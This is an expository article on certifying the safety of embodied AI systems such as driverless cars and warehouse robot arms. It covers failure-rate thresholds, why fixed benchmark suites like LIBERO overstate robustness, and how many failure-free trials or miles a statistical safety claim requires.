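# Safety certification of embodied AI systems under limited testing resources

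## What a safety certificate for an embodied system must show

Embodied AI systems, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and household robots, are machines with sensors and actuators in which a learned model chooses at least part of the behaviour. Before such a machine is used among people, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. A safety certificate records a favourable decision as a claim that the system is safe enough for a named use, together with the evidence and assumptions behind that claim. The issuing authority varies by industry, but in every industry the machine will meet far more situations in service than anyone can test beforehand.

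Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe embodied AI systems as combining two older technologies: industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and software agents such as chatbots, which have some autonomy but no body. The term is partly marketing, as they concede, but it still marks a real boundary. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve it for agents whose learned intelligence works through a continuous loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, so a welding robot that repeats a programmed path would not qualify.

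### The machine and its surroundings

Two examples of embodied systems are a driverless car that carries passengers around one city and a warehouse picking arm that moves goods from a bin into boxes. Each has a policy, the learned rule that turns what the machine senses into what it does. The car's policy turns camera and radar signals into steering and braking, and the arm's policy turns an image of the bin into a movement of the gripper.

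Both machines operate in a closed loop: their actions change what they sense next. A car that brakes late is closer to the pedestrian a moment later. An arm that knocks over a bottle while reaching for a carton faces a different bin on its next attempt. Feng and colleagues treat this loop as the difference that matters for safety, because physical dynamics can amplify an error in perception or planning before anything corrects it. An image recognition error that would only produce a wrong caption on a website can cause a car to crash.

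A scenario is one course of events, from starting conditions to outcome. For example, a cyclist swerves around a parked van at dusk, the car brakes, and the cyclist rides on. For the arm, a scenario might be one attempt to pick one item. The operational design domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks that the safety claim covers. The car's domain might be driving on certain streets below 60 km/h when there is no snow, and the arm's might be picking rigid packages under two kilograms. A narrower domain makes the safety claim easier to support, but it also makes the machine less useful.

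### Testing, verification, validation and certification

Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, and observing the result. Verification means checking that the system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of transport aeroplanes, asks developers both to validate that the safety requirements are complete and correct and to verify that the design meets them.

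Suppose the picking arm must stop whenever the force on its gripper exceeds 50 newtons. An engineer can verify that it does, but validation is needed to determine whether 50 newtons is gentle enough for a human finger, and whether there should also be a requirement about heavy items slipping out of the gripper at speed. If a requirement is missing, the arm can pass every verification and still injure someone.

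Certification is the judgement that all this evidence suffices for the named use. Testing alone rarely provides enough evidence. The FAA notes that engineers traditionally caught design errors by testing exhaustively. For complex, integrated systems, it says, this may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. Its answer is development assurance, which controls how engineers specify, design and check the system, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The FAA was writing about aircraft systems, and the possible states of a learned policy on a public street are even harder to cover.

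### The claim as a formula

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the claim behind a certificate like this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x;\,\phi,\,\pi)}[f(x)] < \theta$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the scenario ends in an unsafe outcome and 0 otherwise. $P$ is the distribution of scenarios in real use, $\phi$ is the behaviour of the machine, and $\pi$ is the behaviour of its surroundings. Since $f$ is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of an unsafe outcome, which is the failure rate. The system is acceptable if its failure rate is below the risk threshold $\theta$.

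The failure rate can depend heavily on $P$. Suppose a worker's hand is in the bin in one of every 100,000 picks, and that the arm closes on the hand every time but makes no other errors. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per item. In a warehouse where staff reach into the bins ten times as often, the same arm with the same software has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. A failure rate therefore depends on both the machine and its conditions of use, and a certificate that omits those conditions has no definite meaning.

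$P$ also depends on the machine, because in a closed loop the machine's actions affect its surroundings. A car that brakes abruptly will cause trouble for the drivers close behind it more often than a car that brakes smoothly. He and colleagues therefore split the surroundings into variables that don't respond to the machine, such as the weather, and variables that do, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures. They propose treating the responsive variables as an adversary, within limits set by law and domain knowledge, so that the failure rate describes a reasonable worst case.

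The formula has two weaknesses. First, if $f$ can only be 0 or 1, a scratched bumper counts the same as a death. The certifier can avoid this by writing a separate claim for each or by letting $f$ take other values, which He and colleagues allow. Second, because the formula averages, the arm in the example satisfies any threshold above 10⁻⁵ even though it crushes every hand it meets. Aviation partly guards against this second problem. In addition to setting probability limits, the FAA requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure result in a catastrophe, so a design that fails this test cannot pass just because the calculated probability is low.

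A much stronger claim is available in principle:

$$\forall x \in X:\ f(x) = 0$$

The stronger claim is that no scenario in the set $X$ is unsafe. This claim does not depend on $P$. If the arm never closes on a hand, nobody needs to know how often hands turn up in bins. He et al. call a proof of this claim provable deterministic safety, and a proof of the threshold claim provable probabilistic safety. They recommend aiming for the threshold claim because, for a complex policy in a varied environment, the stronger proof requires enormous computation and tends to classify many harmless situations as dangerous. To their knowledge, nobody has shown that an automated car will never crash in real traffic.

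A more basic objection to the stronger claim is that developers of automated vehicles can reduce risk to a tolerable degree but never eliminate it, because the vehicles operate in a practically open world and must provide mobility as well as safety (*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, 2025). This seems right for a whole car on a public road. It is less obviously right for a narrow property of a simple component, such as a speed limiter on the arm, where it can be reasonable to prove that a violation will never happen.

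### Where the thresholds come from

He and colleagues quote three values for $\theta$: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for manipulation robots, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for automated vehicles. Their origins show that they measure quite different things, so they don't belong on one scale.

**Aircraft.** He and colleagues cite a European certification specification for small aeroplanes for the 10⁻⁹ figure, but the FAA traces it back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, so it set a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave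 each an equal share of the ceiling, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The 10⁻⁹ figure entered American guidance with the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), which already applied it to a single identified failure condition that could cause the loss of the aircraft. The limit for all system failures combined, which is closer to what the formula above expresses, is a hundred times higher. The FAA also states that these values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Dividing the overall limit among failure conditions requires engineers to list those conditions, and nobody has such a list for a learned driving policy.

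**Manipulation robots.** He and colleagues cite a 2025 *Science Robotics* article by Howe and Liu, on the real-world reliability of robotic manipulation, for the threshold of 10⁻⁴ per item. An arm that handles 600 items an hour handles 10,000 in about 17 hours, so the threshold permits a failure roughly every two working days. No warehouse would accept that if failure meant injury. The figure makes sense only if most failures are dropped, damaged or missed goods. A certifier concerned with hand injuries needs a separate definition of $f$ and a far smaller $\theta$. Otherwise, the arm that closes on every hand would pass even though it would crush a hand about once every four working weeks.

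He et al. describe 5 × 10⁻⁷ as a crash rate for self-driving vehicles. They take the figure from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) describes the method in detail, which makes clear that the unit is road deaths per person per year, and adds a survey in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Each respondent considered either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and rated statements of the form "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with frequencies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. The researchers counted "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance, fitted a curve of acceptance against the logarithm of the frequency, and read off the point at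 which half the respondents accept the risk.

For self-driving vehicles in China, that point was 5 × 10⁻⁷ road deaths per inhabitant per year, which excludes crashes in which everyone survives. In a city of ten million people, this rate would mean five road deaths a year, compared with 1,880 at the Chinese average of 18.8 per 100,000 that Liu and colleagues cite.

Deaths per inhabitant are an awkward basis for a certificate because the denominator counts everyone who lives in the city, including people who never come near one of the cars. A trial fleet of fifty cars could kill four people a year in that city and stay under the threshold. Converting the threshold to a rate per kilometre requires an assumption about how much people drive. At 5,000 vehicle-kilometres per inhabitant per year, it is one death in ten billion kilometres.

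The absolute value is also unstable. Half the South Korean respondents accepted a risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times the Chinese figure. The Chinese respondents who considered human drivers accepted only 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, about one-ninetieth of the risk they live with. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the benefits of driving, for which people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable.

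The comparison between the two kinds of vehicle was more reliable. In both countries, respondents implicitly wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes the researchers' proposal for regulators based on that ratio. A car four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and one about a hundred times as safe as present traffic would be broadly acceptable. A certifier using this work to set a threshold would do better to start from the ratio and a measured human fatality rate per kilometre than from 5 × 10⁻⁷.

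### What limits testing

Whatever the threshold, the machine has to be tested against it, and tests on real hardware are slow. An arm makes one pick at a time, and after many of the trials a person has to put the items back or clean up. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that the Toyota Research Institute compared two ways of training robot policies using 1,800 real-world runs and 47,000 simulated ones. At five minutes per run, including resets, the real-world runs would occupy one robot for 150 hours. That is still far fewer runs than the 10,000 items in which the manipulation threshold permits one failure. Most groups test less. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision–Language–Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025), which tested four policies on four tasks, describes systematic real-world evaluations as scarce.

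Danger also limits testing, because the scenarios that matter most for the car, such as a child running out from behind a bus, are the ones nobody may stage with real people. He et al. list the risk to life and property, along with money and time, among the reasons real-world evaluation does not scale.

Simulation avoids the danger and cleanup of physical tests, but it takes computing time. Each additional variable that describes the surroundings multiplies the number of combinations, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion. Most simulated runs will also be uneventful and provide little information about rare failures.

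Manufacturers also send software updates to whole fleets over the air. Each new version of the policy changes $\phi$, so test results for the old version no longer describe the machine on the road. In aviation, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety analysis. The old analysis may still hold, or the applicant may need a new plan for showing compliance. It is hard to argue that a change to a learned policy is local, since retraining can alter behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect. Systems that keep learning after release are harder still, and Perlo and colleagues name continuous learning as a challenge to existing safety testing. But strict re-approval hinders the improvement of existing systems, as He and colleagues point out. It may also delay fixes for known faults.

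### The kinds of evidence

Developers and regulators therefore work with evidence that falls short of full testing. Statistical theory turns a count of trials and failures into a confidence bound, a limit on the true failure rate that holds with a stated reliability. Simulation supplies many scenarios drawn from an estimate of $P$, and importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Physical trials test the real machine, but only in a few scenarios. Formal verification can prove that $f(x) = 0$ for every scenario that a mathematical model allows. The proof is more manageable when it concerns a safety monitor, a simple component that overrides the policy when a safety condition is about to fail. Service records come from the true $P$, but are available only after the machine has been deployed.

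## Why a fixed test suite works for a classifier and not for a robot

A fixed test suite is a set of test cases chosen in advance and used unchanged for every system. The field of image recognition developed using such suites. A laboratory trains a classifier on one collection of labelled photographs, tests it on a second, held-out collection, and publishes the error rate. That rate can be excellent evidence of the classifier's future performance, but only under conditions that self-driving cars and robot arms mostly do not meet.

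### The held-out test

Suppose a classifier will sort photographs that people upload to a website, and the laboratory draws $n$ test photographs independently and at random from those uploads. Call the true error rate $p$ and the share of errors in the test $\hat{p}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

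With 10,000 photographs, the right-hand side equals 5% when $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.014$. The laboratory can therefore estimate the error rate to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the classifier gets 300 photographs wrong, its true error rate is probably between 1.6% and 4.4%.

Nothing in the formula depends on the model. The classifier may have billions of parameters that nobody understands, and the number of possible photographs may be astronomical, but only $n$ matters. In exchange, the argument needs five conditions:

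- The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.
- The classifier's outputs do not alter its later inputs.
- An average is a sensible summary of the errors.
- Test cases are cheap enough to run by the thousand.
- Nobody has used the test set to build or choose the model.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply the same argument to robot arms by treating a whole run, rather than an image, as the unit. They draw an environment at random from the conditions of use, let the robot act until the run ends, and score the outcome between 0 and 1. The robot can change its surroundings during a run without affecting the next one, which starts afresh. Hoeffding's inequality therefore still applies, so a closed loop does not by itself invalidate the held-out test.

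It is hard to run enough trials on a robot. Most research studies report 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela and colleagues, and 30 trials give a margin of error of 25 percentage points either way. At five minutes each, 10,000 trials would occupy one robot continuously for five weeks. Choosing test cases at random is also hard. A website can sample from its archive of uploads, but nobody has an archive of every street scene a car will meet, and the car's own driving style affects which scenes it meets.

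Averaging test results works for a photo sorter because its mistakes are all about equally serious. A robot's mistakes range from a dropped box to a crushed hand, and the serious ones are rare. A margin of error of 1.4 percentage points is more than a hundred times the threshold for manipulation robots, which is 10⁻⁴ failures per item. With that margin, even a perfectly conducted test on 10,000 random cases could not show that a robot arm meets the threshold.

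### Recorded data and compounding error

Developers often avoid real runs by testing on recordings. They show a driving policy what a human driver saw and compare its choices with the human's. This is called open-loop testing because the policy's choices don't affect what it sees next. The recording shows only situations that good driving led to, so the test contains hardly any of the situations that the policy's own mistakes would lead to.

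Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how misleading this can be. Suppose a policy imitates an expert for $H$ steps, and that in the situations the expert reaches it picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total reward, with at most one point per step, then the result, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it, is:

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{policy}) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

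The square arises because one mistake can lead to others. The policy makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It may then be in situations its training never covered, and in the worst case it fails at every remaining step. Summing this worst case over every possible $t$ gives $\varepsilon H + \varepsilon(H-1) + \dots + \varepsilon$, or about $\varepsilon H^2/2$.

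A car that makes ten decisions a second and errs on one in a thousand would make 0.1 bad decisions on average in ten seconds if each mistake stayed isolated. If mistakes compound, it could lose up to five of the hundred steps in that time. Over a minute, which is six times as long, the possible loss is 36 times as large.

This is a worst case, and how close a real machine comes to it depends on whether it can recover from mistakes. A car that has drifted 20 centimetres towards the kerb can steer back if it has learned how. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a training method that teaches this kind of recovery. The policy drives, an expert marks the right action in the situations it gets into, and the developers retrain the policy on those examples. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) restates the theory for tasks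 in which a single mistake sets the policy back by at most $\mu$ steps, and there the factor $H^2$ shrinks to $\mu H$. If mistakes are irreversible, no such method beats plain imitation in the worst case. Compounding is therefore a smaller worry for lane keeping than for carrying a full glass, and developers can't tell from recorded data alone which kind of task a policy faces.

Experiments with driving policies support the theory, though less cleanly than the formula might suggest. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) collected 80 hours of simulated driving, trained a varied set of steering networks, measured their errors on recorded data, and then let them drive in the same simulator. Error and driving quality were only weakly related, and two networks with identical error could drive dramatically differently. Part of the reason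 is that mean squared error ignores how errors are correlated over time, so it doesn't distinguish random errors, which make a car wobble, from a small constant bias to one side, which takes it off the road.

A later result casts more doubt on recorded tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, achieved the best scores at the time on nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives.

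Wang and colleagues also compared published results for seven planners on recordings and in closed-loop simulation. UniAD planned paths closest to the human driver's, yet its closed-loop driving score was second worst. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs they list give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero, and neither rules out a moderate relationship.

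Recorded tests can do better than this. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores the planned path on progress, collisions and whether it leaves the road, not on its distance from the human driver's path. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving score. *DriveE2E* (2025) also reports some agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results when the recorded scenarios are difficult and varied.

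The 0.90 correlation overstates how well the recordings predict safety, though, because the driving score penalizes slowness and unfinished routes as well as crashes. NAVSIM's collision component correlated with the driving score at only 0.45. SafeDrive, the planner that did best on that component, came fifth of eight in the simulator because it drove too cautiously, which makes for a worse taxi but poses little danger.

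Researchers have largely moved to closed-loop simulation, which removes the problem of recorded inputs because the planner's actions, including its mistakes, affect what it encounters next. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive is now the default benchmark for comparing planners that turn camera images directly into driving. But it still uses a fixed list of 220 routes, each built around one difficult situation.

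### Counting the scenarios

Ten factors with ten levels each produce ten billion combinations. Simulating all of them at one run per second would take 317 years, and a suite of 220 scenarios would cover one in 45 million. Mathematicians call this exponential growth in combinations as factors are added the curse of dimensionality.

A random sample of real operating conditions can still be used to estimate a robot's average performance, however many scenarios are possible, because the error bound from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on that number. But a dangerous combination of conditions that occurs once in a million runs will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 10,000. If a tester picks the scenarios by hand, there is no statistical basis for generalizing from the results to the scenarios left out.

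Assumptions about how failures arise can connect results from tested combinations to untested ones. If every failure depended on just two factors, about 120 well-chosen runs could include every pair of levels, and there would be no need to test all ten billion combinations. Single factors and pairs probably do account for many faults, but the scenarios that worry certifiers tend to combine more factors, such as a cyclist, a parked van, dusk and a wet road.

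Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined eight open autopilots and found that most can fail an easier version of a situation they handle, so testers cannot check only the hardest cases. Most can also complete a manoeuvre from its start but fail to complete it from some point along the way. Without these two kinds of consistency, passing one scenario is little evidence that an autopilot will pass similar ones.

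Li and colleagues also give reasons to distrust simple counts of passes and failures. One automated method generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with irrelevant objects changed. Passes can be just as uninformative. If two cars approach a merge point at the same speed, and a collision is possible only when both are within five metres of it, a car that never reacts will pass whenever the cars' starting distances from it differ by more than ten metres. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* for measuring coverage by the objects, spatial relations and interactions that the tests include, rather than by the number of tests. This would at least expose the duplicates, but someone still has to decide which interactions to count.

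### Robot arms retested under changed conditions

The clearest evidence of how much a high score on a fixed suite means comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. LIBERO is the usual benchmark for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. By 2025, many of these models scored above 95%.

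Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks. The instruction, objects and background stay the same, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. The scores are good evidence that a policy works in those scenes. Several groups changed the scenes to find out whether the scores are evidence of anything more.

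*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors one at a time and retested ten policies. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original runs, 92.4% with new background textures and 85.8% with new lighting. Its success rate fell to 77.1% when the researchers moved objects or added clutter, 59.7% when they moved the main camera, and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Changing the starting pose cut the success rate of another policy, π₀, from 94.2% to 6.6%.

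Some of the apparent robustness had odd causes. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one, so its tolerance of reworded instructions there was not evidence that it understood language. Lighting changes did little harm to policies with a second camera on the arm's wrist. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs after the researchers blacked out the main camera.

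Zhou and colleagues reported a more drastic collapse, from over 90% to 0%, when they moved objects or changed the task. Some of that was a programming error. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain that the released code took the instruction from a file name that had not changed. A policy might be told to fetch the soup while the simulator scored it on fetching the sauce. Chen and colleagues corrected this and retested two policies, π₀.₅ and GR00T-N1.7, with 500 runs for each type of change in each group of tasks. Averaged over the four groups, the success rates were:

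| Change | π₀.₅ | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 92% |
| Objects look different | 87% | 77% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 27% | 1% |
| Different task requested | 26% | 20% |

The error affected the rewording and new-task tests, but not the swapped-position tests, where the collapse in performance is real. The tasks were feasible. On one group of new tasks where π₀.₅ succeeded 11% of the time, a simple program that knew the objects' true positions succeeded in 90 of 100 runs.

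In the table, both policies succeed when the old movement still works and fail when the scene calls for a new one. Chen and colleagues watched 381 runs of π₀.₅ under targeted changes and found that it carried out a familiar behaviour from its training in 69% of them and moved incoherently in only 4%. It usually followed a target that had moved ten centimetres, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. But when two objects had swapped places and then shifted, it reached for whichever object now stood near the old spot.

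To an observer, such a failure looks like a smooth, confident grasp of the wrong thing. The effect also occurs outside simulation. On a real arm with objects in new positions, a conventionally trained policy succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while one trained with the same instruction in different layouts succeeded in 35 of 40.

The largest retest so far is *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which covers 17 policies, 22 changes made before a run and 20 made during it. The policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of unchanged runs, 34% to 71% of runs with a change made beforehand, and 35% to 82% of runs with a change made partway through. The same policy can do much better with one kind of change than the other. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the researchers moved the receiving container before the run, but 29% when they moved it during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded 6% of the time when the change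 came before the run and 61% when it came during the run.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports figures that show how the held-out argument fails. One policy succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 LIBERO runs, or 96.75%. If those runs had been independent draws from the conditions of use, the margin of error would have been three points. Without further training, the same policy succeeded in 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, 17 points lower. More runs of the original tasks would have narrowed the margin but would not have revealed this drop.

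The 80% figure is also not the right number for any actual kitchen or warehouse, because the designers of these suites chose how many variants of each kind to include, and nobody has measured how often a camera shifts or a container moves in service. The suites also count failed tasks, not injuries. An arm that grasps at empty air has failed but may have endangered no one, and a successful run may include a movement that would have hit a bystander. The retests do establish that success on a fixed suite can depend on details that the suite holds constant.

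### Tuning to the test

Once a suite is public, developers work towards it. This does limited harm if they only choose among finished systems. If a laboratory compares 1,000 finished classifiers on the same 10,000 photographs and keeps the best, allowing for the 1,000 comparisons widens the margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3 points. With 500 robot runs, the same correction widens it from 6 points to 10. These figures assume that the candidates existed before anyone saw a result, so they don't cover developers who look at the failures and then redesign the policy.

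Such redesign is normal practice. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes how the developers of the VLANeXt policy tried many designs and kept the combination that scored best on LIBERO-Plus, at 83.9%. LIBERO-Plus also comes with its own training set. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports that its policy scored 79.5% without that set and 82.3% with it.

Training a policy on known weaknesses can fix them. *RageVLA* (2026) presents a policy trained on artificially altered data that succeeds in 96.5% of runs on one group of LIBERO tasks, both in the original layouts and with the objects' positions swapped. It remains unclear whether such training also helps with changes the developers did not anticipate.

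LIBERO-Pro2.0 includes two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on the original LIBERO tasks and the other on LIBERO-Plus data. They succeeded in 59.3% and 59.2% of runs, respectively, with changes made before the run, and in 64.3% and 63.8% with changes made during it. For this policy, training on one set of altered scenes brought no benefit on another. This is a single case, and the real-arm result above shows that well-chosen extra data can help a great deal. Still, a certifier should treat a high score on a public suite as weaker evidence each year the suite stays in use.

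### What a fixed suite can still do

Classifiers can fail in these ways too. The guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality holds only while a classifier's inputs keep coming from the same source, so a program that reads scans well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's scanner. Chen and colleagues describe the arms' behaviour as underspecification, a term from ordinary machine learning. It means that several different rules fit the training data equally well, so training may settle on one that fails elsewhere. Some classifiers even change their own inputs, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

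Some robots nearly meet the conditions under which a fixed test suite works. An arm that picks boxed goods from one conveyor belt behind a fence makes thousands of picks a day from the real stream of goods. Each pick starts more or less afresh, and the fence keeps people's hands away. The difference between a classifier and a robot is therefore one of degree, and it depends more on how open the operational design domain is than on whether the system has a body.

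Even in an open domain, a fixed suite makes a good minimum test. Passing it supports only a narrow claim, but one clear failure can be enough to reject a system. If a car hits a dummy pedestrian who crosses in front of it in daylight, with ample room to stop, that is reason enough to keep it off the road without calculating a confidence bound. Official behavioural competence tests for automated vehicles rely on this logic. However, the scenario must have a safe solution. Li and colleagues warn that many test generators make other cars run stop signs or cut in so sharply that no driver could avoid a crash, and a failure there is no reason to reject the car.

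Fixed scenarios are also useful for comparing systems, as Fei and colleagues acknowledge. Both systems face the same cases, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose a developer runs an old and a new version of a policy on the same 500 scenes, and the results differ on only 12, with the new version failing 11 of those. Its overall success rate has dropped by just two points, well inside the six-point margin for 500 runs. Yet if the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the developer has good reason to suspect that the update made the policy worse. Researchers can also use mathematical methods to choose a small set of scenarios that estimates one particular failure rate, which hand-picked suites are not designed to do.

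A ranking from a fixed test suite may not hold when conditions change. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, the policy FastWAM beats π₀.₅ by 97.8% to 93.3% on the unchanged tasks but loses by 55.9% to 66.7% under the advance changes.

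## Statistical theory on how much failure-free operation a claim needs

Certification requires an upper limit on the system's failure rate. A fixed test suite can expose a bad system or rank two versions of a policy, but it doesn't provide that limit. The most direct way to get it is to run the machine under its real operating conditions and count the failures. If there are none, a short calculation gives the limit.

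### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a machine fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and the tester looks for the value at which its probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

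The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A machine with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have less than a 5% chance of completing $n$ trials without a failure, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. After 30,000 failure-free trials, the bound is one in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies whatever the failure rate, would give a margin of about 0.8 percentage points for the same trials, nearly eighty times as wide as that bound.

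The threshold of 10⁻⁴ for manipulation robots therefore requires about 30,000 items without a failure. An arm that handles 600 items an hour would need 50 hours, so a warehouse could run the test in little more than a working week. Such testing becomes impractical when failure means injury, because the permitted failure rate is much lower. If a certifier allowed one crushed hand in 100 million picks, the arm would have to make 300 million picks without one, which would take 57 years of continuous work. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would require three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Importance sampling can sometimes reduce these baseline counts.

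A test that allows no failures is also hard for good machines to pass. An arm that fails half as often as the threshold permits has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 items without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure rate must be almost sixty times lower than the threshold.

Testers can instead plan for a few failures and run longer. If they allow up to $k$ failures, they need enough trials that a machine exactly at the threshold would have only a 5% chance of failing $k$ times or fewer. For the arm, this means about 47,000 items with one failure, 63,000 with two and 170,000 with ten. They have to choose $k$ before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans for 30,000 clean items, sees one failure and then extends the run to 47,000. An arm exactly at the threshold now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

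### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more often than that, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million miles with one death.

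To convert miles into years, Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving 24 hours a day, every day, at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

The report also covers injuries and crashes, and two tasks that are harder than using a failure-free record to show that a fleet matches human drivers. All figures below are for 95% confidence, with the fleet's driving time in brackets.

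| Task | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

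Small improvements take many miles to demonstrate because chance can hide them. Over five billion miles, human drivers would kill about 54 people, and cars that are 20% safer would kill about 43. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by six or seven either way, so a test of this length would detect the improvement only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires the 11 billion miles in the table. For a 5% improvement, that rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the imaginary fleet nearly 10,000 years.

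Large improvements are much easier to detect. The surveyed public wanted cars to be up to five times as safe as human drivers. If a car is that safe, a test of about 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths has an 87% chance of showing that it is safer than a human driver. The fleet would still need 26 years to drive that far. Showing that the car is at least five times as safe would take at least 1.4 billion miles.

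Crashes are more practical to test than deaths, since a developer can collect the 65 million miles in the table. But a low crash rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the same share of crashes is fatal for machines as for people, and nobody knows this in advance. The table's figures are also somewhat too low, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They note that a test that allowed for this uncertainty would need even more driving.

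Derek Jones, who works on software engineering, criticized the 100-car fleet on a system safety mailing list. He called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the report is about whether to allow mass operation in the first place, not whether cars already in mass operation have proved safe. This seems right, because a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation, and commercial fleets had not yet accumulated their mileage when someone had to approve their first trips.

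### The same limit in aircraft software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

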